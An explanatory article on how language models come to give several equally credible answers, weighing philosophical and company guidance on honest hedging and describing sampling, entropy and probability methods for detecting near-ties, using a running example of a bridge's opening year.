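# Honest answers when several candidates are equally credible

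## How a language model comes to hold several answers at once

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a passage continues by training on a very large amount of text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which is a word or a piece of one). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. To produce text, a program picks one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Answering a question works the same way, because the training text contains many questions followed by answers. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" the most likely next word is "Charles", and after "Charles" it is "Darwin".

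For Darwin, nearly all of the probability is on one answer, but for a more obscure fact it may be spread across several. Suppose someone asks a model 100 times when a certain bridge opened, each time in a fresh conversation. The model answers 1931 in 42 conversations, 1932 in 40, 1934 in ten and 1958 in eight. These shares are the model's *answer distribution* for the question. Replies that differ only in wording count as one answer, as when Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group "Paris" with "It's Paris" in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Two answers with equal shares are tied. If the gap is too small to matter or to measure, as with 42 and 40, they are in a near-tie. The model's "confidence" in 1931 is 42%, which describes its outputs and does not imply that it feels doubt.

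A person who asks once doesn't see these probabilities. Systems usually sample each word at random according to its probability, so a single reply has a 42% chance of being 1931 and an 8% chance of being 1958. Two people who ask separately will get different years about 65% of the time. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most likely word, so the reply is 1931 every time and looks stable. Systems that sample can also adjust the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.1 raises "all" from 44% to 95%. The same temperature would hardly settle the bridge question, because if the model produced each year in one step, 1931 would rise only to 62% and 1932 would still have 38%.

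*SAGE* (2026), a paper on training models to express uncertainty in words, describes the problem in general terms. A model can give the same reply whether nearly all the probability is on one answer or is spread widely over many, and the reply doesn't show which. For example, a reader can't distinguish this model's "1931" from the "1931" of a model that gives that answer 97 times in 100.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that models tend to favor the correct answer even though training text contradicts itself. In the paper's main training sets, each problem occurs twice, once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one, so a model that merely copied frequencies would split evenly between them. The figures 42 and 40 therefore can't be read simply as counts of the training documents that give each answer.

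After the first pass over raw text, developers train the model further by rewarding good replies, which changes each answer's share again. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training often collapses the distribution onto one dominant answer, because rewarding a single correct reply favors repeating the best guess. An answer distribution is therefore specific to one model at one setting, and it is direct evidence of what that model will output but only indirect evidence about bridges.

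### Four situations that look alike

When a language model gives several different answers to one question, an outside observer sees only the answers. The variation can have at least four causes, and the right reply depends on which one applies.

**A gap in knowledge.** The bridge opened in only one year, and the model does not know which. Farquhar and colleagues found that a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, even with identical instructions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because he was born in autumn. The true answer may therefore not be among a model's candidates.

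"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a statistical explanation. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so it has to guess the ones it has rarely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper predicts that a model newly pretrained on that text will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. When a model doesn't know a fact, it should look it up or, if it can't, tell the reader that it doesn't know.

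A request for the name of a firm that worked on the bridge may have a dozen correct answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a request for an animal that lives in the desert. If a model spreads its probability evenly over N valid answers, each gets 1/N, so each of twelve firms gets about 8%. That low share doesn't reflect any doubt, so naming any one of the firms without hedging is a good reply.

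A clinical case from Puri and colleagues shows that several correct answers can exist alongside a gap in knowledge. A patient has fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. The doctor does not know whether the cause is appendicitis or a kidney stone, but a blood count and a urine test are both correct next steps.

An answer's share of responses can also mislead by making a valid answer look unlikely. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories where many words would do. When asked for a vegetable, the models answered "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" only 4 times out of 828, though both are vegetables. Where many answers are valid, an answer's share reflects the models' habits and is useless as a measure of credibility.

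A near-tie between two answers can come from an ambiguous question. If trains first crossed the bridge in 1931 and cars in 1932, the model could have both facts right and still show the same near-tie between the two years. (The bridge in the running example has a single opening date, so ambiguity can't explain the near-tie there.) When the question is ambiguous, the sensible reply is to ask what the person meant, or to say which reading each answer fits. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, give an example about the release of the first Harry Potter film: if the question means the global premiere, the answer is 4 November 2001.

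However, ambiguous questions often produce no visible spread in a model's answers. Goloburda and colleagues took 539 clear questions and removed the detail that made each one answerable. They tested five models from 2024 and 2025, none of them reasoning models. The models overwhelmingly picked an arbitrary reading and almost never asked for clarification. A model that picks the same reading each time will answer consistently even though the question is ambiguous.

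Some questions are contested, such as whether the bridge was worth what it cost. People who agree on every figure can still disagree about the answer, and there may be no single fact that the model is missing. "I don't know" and "60% yes" would both be odd replies. A fair reply sets out the main positions and what divides them.

Here too, the samples may not show the range of plausible answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which a model took the roles of five described people and answered each of 20 opinion questions 50 times in each role. In 57 of the 100 combinations of question and role, all 50 answers were identical. Some of this consistency is reasonable, because one person may well hold one opinion. But real people who fit the same short description do not all agree, and the identical answers don't reflect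 that disagreement.

Researchers use two older labels for uncertainty. "Epistemic" uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and "aleatoric" uncertainty is inherent in the task. Goloburda and colleagues note that the labels fit language poorly, since an ambiguous question stops being ambiguous once the person clarifies it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva use the two words the other way round.

### Calibration and faithfulness

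"I'm 42% sure it was 1931" can be honest in two senses. *Calibration* means that stated confidence matches how often the model is right, so about 42% of the claims it makes at 42% confidence should be true. *Faithfulness* means that the confidence a reply conveys matches the confidence the model has, whether or not the answer is right. Some papers, including *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), call faithfulness "faithful calibration", which makes the two easier to confuse.

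Yona and colleagues turned faithfulness into a score. For a reply that makes a single claim it is

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim based on its wording alone. Confidence is the share of fresh samples that do not contradict the claim. "It opened in 1931" has a decisiveness of about 1 and a confidence of 0.42, so its faithfulness score is 0.42. "I'm about 40% sure it opened in 1931" scores 0.98. The calculation doesn't use the true year, so the second reply would be just as faithful if the bridge had opened in 1958.

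A model's stated confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still unfaithful on every question. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about other bridges. On 50 of them, it returns the same year in every sample, and that year is always right. On the other 50, its samples split evenly between two years, and the year it states is right half the time. If it attaches "I'm 75% sure" to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, because 75 of the 100 answers are right. But its stated confidence is unfaithful every time, 25 points too low on the first 50 questions and 25 points too high on the rest. Because that confidence is the same for every answer, it doesn't help a reader decide which dates to check.

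A model can also be faithful but badly calibrated. Yona and colleagues imagine a model trained on conspiracy forums that has absorbed a falsehood and repeats it consistently. If it states the falsehood without hedging, its wording matches its samples but expresses too much confidence in a false claim. To be calibrated, it would have to express doubt that its samples do not show.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that faithfulness is the better of the two aims for developers because it is more feasible. Knowing which particular answers are wrong requires information about the world that the model may lack, whereas it can in principle always access its own confidence. They accept that a faithful model will still make confident mistakes, which only better knowledge can remove. The argument seems strong for a near-tie like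 1931 and 1932, because the samples are split whatever the correct answer is. It does not help in the birthday case if a model returns the same wrong date every time.

### Five replies to the bridge question

The model, or whoever designs it, has five basic forms of reply to choose from.

- It can give one year: "It opened in 1931."
- It can hedge that year, using words that mark it as uncertain: "I think it opened in 1931."
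- It can give a list, or *answer set*, such as "1931 or 1932", which claims that the correct year is one of those named and matches 82 of the 100 samples.
- It can answer at a coarser *granularity*, meaning less specifically, with "the early 1930s", which fits 92 of the samples and gives up the exact year.
- It can abstain: "I don't know."

An answer can also hedge and list the candidates in one sentence. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, asked what a model should reply about the main city of France when its samples mostly name Paris but sometimes Toulouse or Marseille. Their preferred reply puts 75% on Paris and then names the other two. For the bridge, a similar reply would be something like "probably 1931 or 1932, and I can't tell which."

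## When a single confident answer misleads

Taken literally, "It opened in 1931" is a claim about a bridge, and the model's 42% confidence has no bearing on whether it is true. But most people who read the sentence also assume that the model has good grounds for this particular year. If the bridge did open in 1931, they have the right date but are still wrong about the model's grounds for it. The low odds are therefore only one objection to the flat answer. Philosophers disagree about what a speaker owes a listener in such a case, and on at least one serious account the flat answer is acceptable.

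### Assertion and knowledge

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the rule that people should assert only what they know. One argument for it uses a lottery. The organizers have drawn the winning number but not announced it, and a woman holds one of a million tickets. If a friend tells her flatly "Your ticket didn't win," he is almost certainly right, but she can fairly object that he doesn't know that. He could have said "It almost certainly didn't win." If even those odds don't justify a flat assertion, 42% doesn't either. The rule also explains why "How do you know?" is a natural response to a flat statement, and why "It opened in 1931, but I don't know that it did" sounds odd.

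Williamson's critics have proposed weaker rules. Matt Weiner (2005) argues that an assertion needs only to be true, and Igor Douven (2006) that it needs to be rationally credible. Jennifer Lackey (2007) requires that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim, whether or not she does. Her example is a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it properly because she recognizes the evidence. None of these rules justifies answering "1931" without qualification. If the sample shares roughly reflect the odds, that answer is more likely false than true, and a two-point lead over the next year hardly makes it reasonable to believe outright.

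A rule that asks only for belief is harder to apply, even setting aside the dispute over whether sample shares are beliefs, because "belief" can mean thinking something or being sure of it. *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) describes a student called Latif who has offers from four law schools. Past applicants with the same offers went to Yale 38% of the time, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and NYU 12%. "I think he'll go to Yale" is a normal thing to say. If that is enough for belief, a model with 42% on 1931 believes the bridge opened in 1931, and the rule allows it to answer 1931 without qualification. The rule would forbid that answer if belief required being sure.

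The strict rules also forbid too much. They would rule out even "1931 or 1932", which is not known to be true either, since 18 of the 100 samples give some other year. Dorst and Mandelkern collect everyday exchanges that would break a rule requiring speakers to be certain of what they say. In one, someone asked whether rain will cancel a concert replies "Nah, it'll happen", and nobody supposes that she is certain. A rule that forbids her reply can't fully explain what is wrong with the model's.

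### The reply as a best guess

Dorst and Mandelkern propose a different basic rule, "Say Your Guess", under which people should answer a question with their best guess. Their evidence is that speakers often state things they are unsure of but don't skip over a more likely candidate. For example, if Yale is the most likely candidate, nobody would answer "Harvard or Stanford".

A good guess, on their theory, balances the chance of being right against how much the guess narrows things down. Its expected value is

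value = P × J^Q

where P is the probability that the guess is true and Q is the share of the possible answers that it excludes. J is a number, 1 or more, for how much the guesser cares about being specific. A false guess is worth nothing, however specific it was. At J = 1 only truth counts, so the best guess is the one that names every possibility. As J grows, narrower guesses gain on broader ones.

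For the bridge there are four candidate years, so "1931" excludes three quarters of them and "1931 or 1932" excludes half.

| Guess | P | Q | Value at J = 1 | Value at J = 5 | Value at J = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 0.42 | 3/4 | 0.42 | 1.40 | 3.36 |
| 1931 or 1932 | 0.82 | 1/2 | 0.82 | 1.83 | 3.28 |
| 1931, 1932 or 1934 | 0.92 | 1/4 | 0.92 | 1.38 | 1.84 |
| Any of the four | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

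The best guess names three or all four years when J is below about 1.6, the pair when J is between about 1.6 and 14.5, and "1931" when J is higher. So someone who cares enough about precision can defend answering "1931" alone.

That defense doesn't cover every unhedged answer a model gives. No value of J makes "1934" or "1958" a best guess, because replacing either with 1931 raises P and leaves Q unchanged. Yet a system that samples its replies will give one of those two years in 18 of every 100 conversations. "1932" fails for the same reason, but only narrowly. If 1931 and 1932 were exactly tied, Dorst and Mandelkern would allow either, as they allow a person to call heads on a fair coin.

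Dorst and Mandelkern also suggest that people tend to settle on a J that makes one guess stand out from the alternatives. They measure how much a guess can stand out by dividing its value by that of its best competitor, at the J most favorable to the guess. For the bridge, "1931 or 1932" reaches 1.32, while "1931" reaches only 1.05 because "1932" always has nearly the same value. They present this as a tendency, not a requirement, and base it on their own sense of which guesses sound natural. They knew of no experiments on these patterns when they wrote.

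The result depends heavily on how many possibilities are open, and the model uses four. A person who has no idea when the bridge opened may consider ten years possible. For her, "1931 or 1932" excludes eight of them and "1931" excludes nine. If the six extra years have negligible probability, J must exceed about 800 before the single year is the better answer. With all hundred years of the century open, J would have to be a 30-digit number. For simplicity, Dorst and Mandelkern assume that the same possibilities are open for the guesser and for the conversation, which is rarely true when someone looks up a date. A listener who knows less loses less precision by hearing a second year.

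Single guesses can also conflict with each other. The model's best guess at when the bridge opened is 1931, but if someone asks "Did the bridge open in 1931?", its better guess is no, by 58 to 42. Dorst and Mandelkern accept this and hold that a guess is always relative to a question. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) argues that rational inquiry seems to require guesses at an open question and at the matching yes-or-no question to agree, and that a familiar appeal to context doesn't remove the conflict. This is a practical problem for a model that answers many people, because one person may ask when the bridge opened and read "1931" while another asks whether it opened in 1931 and reads "No", with no sign of doubt in either reply. Answering "1931 or 1932" avoids the conflict, because the model should also say yes if someone asks whether the bridge opened in one of those two years.

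The biggest weakness of the defense is that the listener has to know she is getting a guess. Quillien (2025), in *Experimenting With Guesses*, describes a race in which a horse called Ajax has a 40% chance of winning and Benji has 38%, and calls "Ajax" a good guess. But the question there is "Can you guess who will win?", and the reader can see the odds. Someone who asks when a bridge opened hasn't asked for a guess and can't see the odds. Dorst and Mandelkern themselves observe that speakers use phrases like "surely" and "I'd guess" to show how much a guess reflects confidence and how much it reflects a wish to be informative. They are also open to the idea that full assertions require certainty, while ordinary remarks need only be best guesses. An answer of "1931" with no qualifying phrase could be either kind of statement.

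### What the listener infers

In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people understand more than a sentence literally states. He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, which includes giving as much information as the purpose requires and not saying anything without adequate evidence. In one of his examples, a man planning a trip through France wants to visit a friend and asks where the friend lives. The reply is "Somewhere in the South of France." That is less than he needs, so he concludes that the speaker doesn't know which town. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature.

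The same reasoning works in reverse for an exact answer. The reply about the bridge gives a single year, which a cooperative speaker would do only with adequate evidence for that year over others. If another year were almost as likely, mentioning it would take two more words and would matter to anyone relying on the date. The listener therefore concludes that no other year is close. That conclusion is false here even if the stated year is correct, because the evidence supports another year about as well.

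A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. Someone can say "1931, though 1932 is about as likely," so the claim that 1931 has no close rival isn't part of the literal meaning of "1931." Context can also cancel the implicature. In a pub quiz, where a team must write down one answer, nobody infers from "1931" that the team thought 1932 was much less likely. People also don't read confidence into the next word that a phone keyboard offers. Listeners draw the inference only when they expect that the speaker would have mentioned a close rival.

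A flat answer can also mislead when there is no close rival. Suppose 1931 still had 42 of the 100 samples, but the other 58 each named a different year. Answering "1931" flatly would suggest much better evidence than the model has. A list of alternatives would be useless here, so "I think it was 1931" is about the best the model can do, whereas in a near-tie it can add something short and specific.

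Of the three accounts, Grice's seems to fit the bridge case best. It explains why the same word is harmless in a quiz but misleading in reply to a sincere question. A rule that we assert only what we know doesn't easily explain this difference. Grice's account also explains how a true answer can mislead, and it allows guesses that both sides recognize as guesses. It can apply to a language model even though Grice was describing speakers with intentions and a model may have none. The reader needs only a reasonable expectation about how the system replies, and developers have encouraged one.

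### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character it wants them to have. Under the constitution's honesty norms, Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and avoid creating false impressions, even through technically true statements. A model that can detect the split between 1931 and 1932 but answers only "1931" goes against both norms, even if 1931 is correct. The constitution also counsels against deliberate vagueness and "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help. "Sometime in the twentieth century" matches all 100 samples, but a model with 82% on two years would be withholding most of the information it has.

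OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the corresponding document for that company's models, and it is more specific about wording. Its rule of thumb is to express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", with more care as the doubt grows and as mistakes become more serious. The word "should" covers a reader who trusts every date she sees and won't change her behavior unless something prompts her to. These passages come from the version of 27 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company revised the document that December and again in August 2026, when it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

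OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. The model must answer the bridge question without knowing which outcome it will get, so the ranking alone doesn't determine the best reply. Suppose 1931 has a 42% chance of being right. Then "I think it opened in 1931" is better than "It opened in 1931" if the gain from hedging a wrong answer is more than about 0.72 times the loss from hedging a right one (0.42 divided by 0.58). That is a fairly low bar, but the ranking can't confirm that hedging meets it, because it gives only the order of the outcomes and not the size of the gaps between them. It also has no separate place for "1931 or 1932". If a pair that contains the true year counts as a hedged right answer, "1931 or 1932" has an 82% chance of being one, compared with 42%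 for "I think it opened in 1931".

By default, OpenAI wants its models to express doubt in ordinary language, without percentages unless someone asks for them. In a near-tie, "1931 or 1932, about equally likely" gives the reader nearly as much information as "42% for 1931 and 40% for 1932."

The suggested phrases are more of a problem. OpenAI offers "I think" or "It might be" for when the assistant has a leading guess that could well be wrong, and "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" for when it has no leading guess. A two-way tie has no leader, so on a literal reading the model should reply "I don't know." The flat answer conveyed too much confidence, but this reply conveys too little, because it would equally suit a model whose samples spread evenly over a hundred years. Here, two years account for 82 of the 100 samples.

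The advice can also be read more generously. OpenAI presents the phrases only as examples, and "I'm not sure whether it was 1931 or 1932" uses one of them while keeping both years. A leading guess can also be a pair, as it can for Dorst and Mandelkern, in which case following the advice gives "I think it was 1931 or 1932." OpenAI separately approves of ranges for uncertain quantities. In its example about Ice Age extinctions, "100-150 species" is acceptable and "127 species" is a violation. A plain "I don't know" better suits a question on which the model has nothing useful to offer. One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a hash (a long string that a program computes from a piece of text) that the model hasn't memorized. The model should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can compute the hash.

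If a company publishes guidance that its assistant will say "I think" when its best guess may well be wrong, a reader has more reason to take an answer without "I think" as a sign of confidence. But OpenAI states that its production models don't yet fully follow its published guidance, so a reader who reasons this way is relying on a goal rather than a description of how the models currently behave.

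### Picking one of several answers

An unexplained selection does not always mislead. In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing, where a person has a reason to prefer one option, from picking, where a person wants one of the options but has no reason to prefer any. A shopper facing a shelf of identical cans of soup picks one. This is not irrational, since any can will do and leaving without soup is worse.

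If someone asks for the name of one of the dozen firms that worked on a bridge, any of those names is a correct answer. But if they ask "Which firm built the bridge?", a single name suggests that there was only one, so a true answer can still mislead. People also sometimes ask for one thing when they would welcome several. Askell and colleagues give the example of a request for "a word that means happy", where giving a single word may take the user too literally.

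The model, too, is picking when it answers 1931 or 1932, because it has no good reason to prefer either. But the cans are equally good, whereas at most one of the years is correct, and the model has no preference because it can't tell them apart. Which year is correct matters a great deal to the person putting the date on a plaque.

An assistant can sometimes avoid misleading the user by saying that its pick is arbitrary. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the assistant take a side in a debate, and in the approved reply the assistant says it is tossing an imaginary coin, which lands on yes. This works because the user already knows the other side. "I'm tossing a coin here: 1931" is honest about the doubt, but it doesn't tell the reader that 1932 is the other year to check. It is enough for a novelist who needs a plausible date, or for someone who already has both years and wants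 help choosing. Otherwise the reply should include the other year.

### A test for flat answers

These considerations suggest a test. Suppose the person sees the model's 100 samples right after reading the flat answer. The answer misled her if the samples give her good reason to treat it differently and nothing in the exchange had told her to expect a guess or an arbitrary pick.

A historian who saw that 42 samples gave one year and 40 gave another would look the date up before printing it, so the single answer "1931" misled her. A single answer doesn't mislead a quiz player who asked for a guess, or someone who wanted the name of any one firm. If 97 of the samples had said 1931, few readers would do anything differently after seeing the counts. Like the faithfulness score, this test ignores the true year, so it can't detect errors that the model makes consistently.

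A single confident answer can also mislead without any intent to deceive. Lying by omission, as OpenAI defines it, involves deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. A system that draws one sample and prints it hasn't deliberately withheld 1932, and may have no way of detecting it. The reader still gets the same false impression, and whoever built the system is responsible for it.

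A reader may only want to know whether the bridge is older than the Second World War. In that case, 92 of the samples support the same conclusion, and the choice between 1931 and 1932 doesn't matter. But the model usually has no information about the reader's purpose, and people later use dates for other purposes. Since a second year adds only a few words, it seems better to include it unless the purpose is clear.

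Restrictive formats are another difficulty. A user who asks for "just the year, please" can still be told "1931 or 1932", but a database field that accepts only four digits has no room for both. OpenAI classes its advice on uncertainty as a guideline, which context alone can override, whereas only an explicit instruction can override its rule against lying. An answer may therefore legitimately omit the hedge when the format is strict. The uncertainty then has to be recorded elsewhere, such as in a note beside the field, and the developer has to provide the space for it.

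A long reply can be likely to contain an error even when each claim in it is probably right. Suppose a timeline contains 20 dates, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. Stating any one of them flatly would mislead hardly anyone, but the chance that all 20 are right is only about 36%. Hedging every date would make the timeline unreadable and wouldn't help anyone find the error. When a significant portion of a reply is uncertain, OpenAI suggests placing a qualifier near the doubtful part or at the end. For the timeline, one general caution at the end would cover the 95% dates, and a much less certain date would need its own note.

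When the stakes are high, even a hedged guess can be the wrong reply. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI counts "It looks like ibuprofen" as a violation, and the approved reply says that the label is hard to make out and asks for the name. Dorst and Mandelkern similarly distinguish having a best guess from voicing it, since someone who would be punched for any mistake would be sensible to keep a good guess to herself.

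### Feigned doubt

A reply can also convey less confidence than the model has. If 97 of 100 samples give 1931, "I'm about 40% sure it opened in 1931" has a faithfulness score of 0.43, almost the same as the 0.42 for an unhedged "1931" in the running example. "1931 or 1932" would also mislead, because it suggests that both years are serious candidates when 1932 barely appears in the samples.

OpenAI treats needless hedging as a minor fault. The hash of the word "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, and a model that has memorized it should state it without a hedge. Adding "If I remember correctly" to the right string is a minor issue, while giving a wrong string is a violation with or without a hedge. That ranking seems right for a single answer, because a needless hedge wastes only a little of the reader's time, while a reader may act on a confident error. Hedging does more harm when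 a model hedges everything. Readers who see "I think" before Paris as well as before 1931, the bridge's date, soon learn to ignore the phrase and no longer notice when it marks real doubt.

Models sometimes feign doubt because they have been instructed to. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has built a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to deflect or say it doesn't know when users ask which model it runs on. OpenAI approves the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." OpenAI also tells its models to answer as if they didn't know something when a straight answer would reveal information that a higher-level rule protects. There may be good reasons for this secrecy, and a refusal can itself give a secret away. But OpenAI recommends the same wording for real uncertainty, so a user who reads "I'm not sure" can't always tell whether the model is unsure.

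## How to tell whether answers are tied

The developer needs a way to detect that 1931 and 1932 are nearly tied before a reply can mention both. The most direct way is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often each answer appears.

1. Ask the question repeatedly, each time in a fresh conversation. Use the same prompt as the real system and a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are.
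2. Group the replies that mean the same thing.
3. Count each group and divide by the total. For the bridge, the shares are 42%, 40%, 10% and 8%.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares, a single number for how widely the answers spread.
5. Compare the two largest shares.

### Grouping and entropy

Farquhar and colleagues put two replies in the same group if each implies the other, a test called two-way entailment. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes it, a program takes the replies one at a time, adds each to an existing group if it passes this test with a member of that group, and otherwise starts a new group. A separate language model judges whether one reply implies another. "1931" implies "the early 1930s" but not the other way round, so the program would put those replies in separate groups even though both could be true.

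*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses a method that needs less compute. It turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups replies whose similarity exceeds 0.75. This looks risky for dates, because two sentences that differ in one digit may well count as similar. For this reason, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o compare replies in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, and its judgments closely matched human ones in a check of 300 cases. For a question about a year, the simplest method is to have a second model extract the year from each reply.

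Semantic entropy is the entropy of the resulting groups:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of group k. It is 0 if every reply agrees and 1.39 if four answers have equal shares. The bridge scores 1.16.

Entropy alone can't identify a tie. Suppose another model answers 1931 in 70 samples and gives six other years in five samples each. Its entropy is 1.15, almost the same as for the bridge, but 1931 is far ahead. An entropy below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) does rule out an exact tie for first place. Entropy is also not a probability of error. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) points out that such scores rank answers well but need a curve fitted on questions with known answers before anyone can read them as probabilities.

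### How many samples it takes

Another 100 samples from the same model might easily give 37 for 1931 and 45 for 1932. The standard error of the lead, which measures how much it would typically vary between such batches, is

standard error = √[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest shares and n is the number of samples. For the bridge, this is √[(0.82 − 0.0004) / 100], or about 9 points. The observed lead is 2 points, so the 95% interval runs from 16 points behind to 20 points ahead. If the two years were exactly tied, the 82 samples that name one of them would still split at least as unevenly as 42 to 40 about 91% of the time.

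If the true lead is 2 points, it takes roughly 8,000 samples to shrink the margin of error to 2 points. With that many samples, the test would detect the lead only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 16,000 samples.

It is usually enough to know whether 1931's lead could be big enough to justify leaving out 1932, without knowing whether it is really 2 points. If the developer decides that a lead of less than 10 points makes no difference, the first 100 samples don't establish a near-tie, because they are compatible with a 20-point lead. With 500 samples and the same shares, the interval would run from about 6 points behind to 10 points ahead, which is just enough. With 20 samples, the number Wang and colleagues drew per question, the standard error is 20 points, which is small enough to distinguish a split from near-unanimity but too large to show how close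 the split is.

The standard error covers only random variation between samples under one wording of the question. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) describes a hard mathematics problem on which the model Qwen3-8B chose E, the correct option. Across seven rewordings with the same meaning, it chose E twice and A three times and gave no valid option in the other two. It therefore seems better to spread 100 samples over several wordings than to draw them all from one.

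More capable models also vary in their answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people. The best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeat and on close variants of the same task. That figure is probably too low for questions about dates, since the benchmark grew from prompts that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The result is a reason not to trust a single sample, but it doesn't show that ties are common, because a model that is right 97% of the time has a clear leading answer.

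### Token probabilities, stated confidence and self-assessment

A developer with access to the model's probabilities can read off the figures for "1931" and "1932" with no sampling error. They have to add up the probabilities for every wording of each answer, since "1931" and "It opened in 1931" have separate probabilities. They also have to choose the text that comes before the answer, and this choice matters a great deal.

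Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five small open models on four sets of questions and measured the probability of each answer after different prompts. The average probability was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The prompt also changed how the answers ranked. A right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt (chance is 50%). Most of that change came from the instruction in the prompt, and moving the word "Answer:" made little difference.

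Kim and Kang also compared pairs of answers that one model gave to the same question under two different prompts. When scored after the bare question, the two answers were within a point of each other on average. When scored after the prompt that had produced one of them, that answer was 19 points higher. Because a near-tie under one prompt can be a clear lead under another, developers should measure ties under the prompt that the real system uses.

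Asking the model how sure it is takes much less computation than sampling, but the replies are often far too confident. In Wang and colleagues' tests on single-answer questions, Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, gave an average confidence of 94.8% but answered 48.0% of the questions correctly.

The developer can also ask the model about each candidate separately, first "Is 1931 correct?" and then "Is 1932 correct?" The scores don't have to add up to 100%, so two firms that both worked on the bridge can both score 90%. If two incompatible years both score 90%, the developer knows that the scores are wrong.

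However, equal scores are weak evidence of a tie, because models are poor at rating answers. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate, the correct answer averaged only 6 points more than a plausible wrong one. It scored the same in 46% of pairs and lower in 22%. On one set of questions, switching between two accepted names for the same correct answer moved the rating by 11 points. Kim and Kang also cite a finding from *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) that chat models rate an answer higher when it appears as their own than when the prompt presents it as the user's. A fair comparison would therefore present 1931 and 1932 in identical wording, in fresh conversations, without mentioning that the model had suggested either.

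### When several answers are correct

Answers can also split because several of them are right. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes high semantic entropy as a sign that the model is alternating between "factually incompatible answers". Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the answers are compatible.

MACE is a set of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. The questions cover award winners, office holders, regions, types of number, rivers and languages, and all have the form "Name one X that satisfies Y". Widening a range of years, for example, adds correct award winners without changing the rest of the question. Each combination of topic and number of answers has 500 questions. Experts checked the underlying facts, partly to make sure the lists of correct answers were complete, since a right answer missing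 from a list would look wrong.

Wang and colleagues then compared 15 ways of measuring confidence on models from four families. One was consistency, the share of 20 sampled answers that match the chosen answer. The table gives some results for Llama-3.1-70B. Its last column is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one when the test mixes all four kinds of question.

| Measure | One correct answer | Six correct answers | Right answer scores higher |
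|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% | n/a |
| Consistency | 51.3% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Semantic entropy, as a confidence score | 60.8% | 45.2% | 72.5% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 92.3% | 55.8% |
| Model judges its answer, given a list of candidates | 88.1% | 87.8% | 71.1% |

As the number of correct answers rises, the model is right more often but looks less confident by most measures. For instance, when asked to name a winner of the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, the model alternates between Martin Perl and Frederick Reines, who shared it. This alternation lowers its confidence as measured by consistency. The model's own judgment of whether its answer is correct barely changes, because it can check whether Perl won without choosing between him and Reines.

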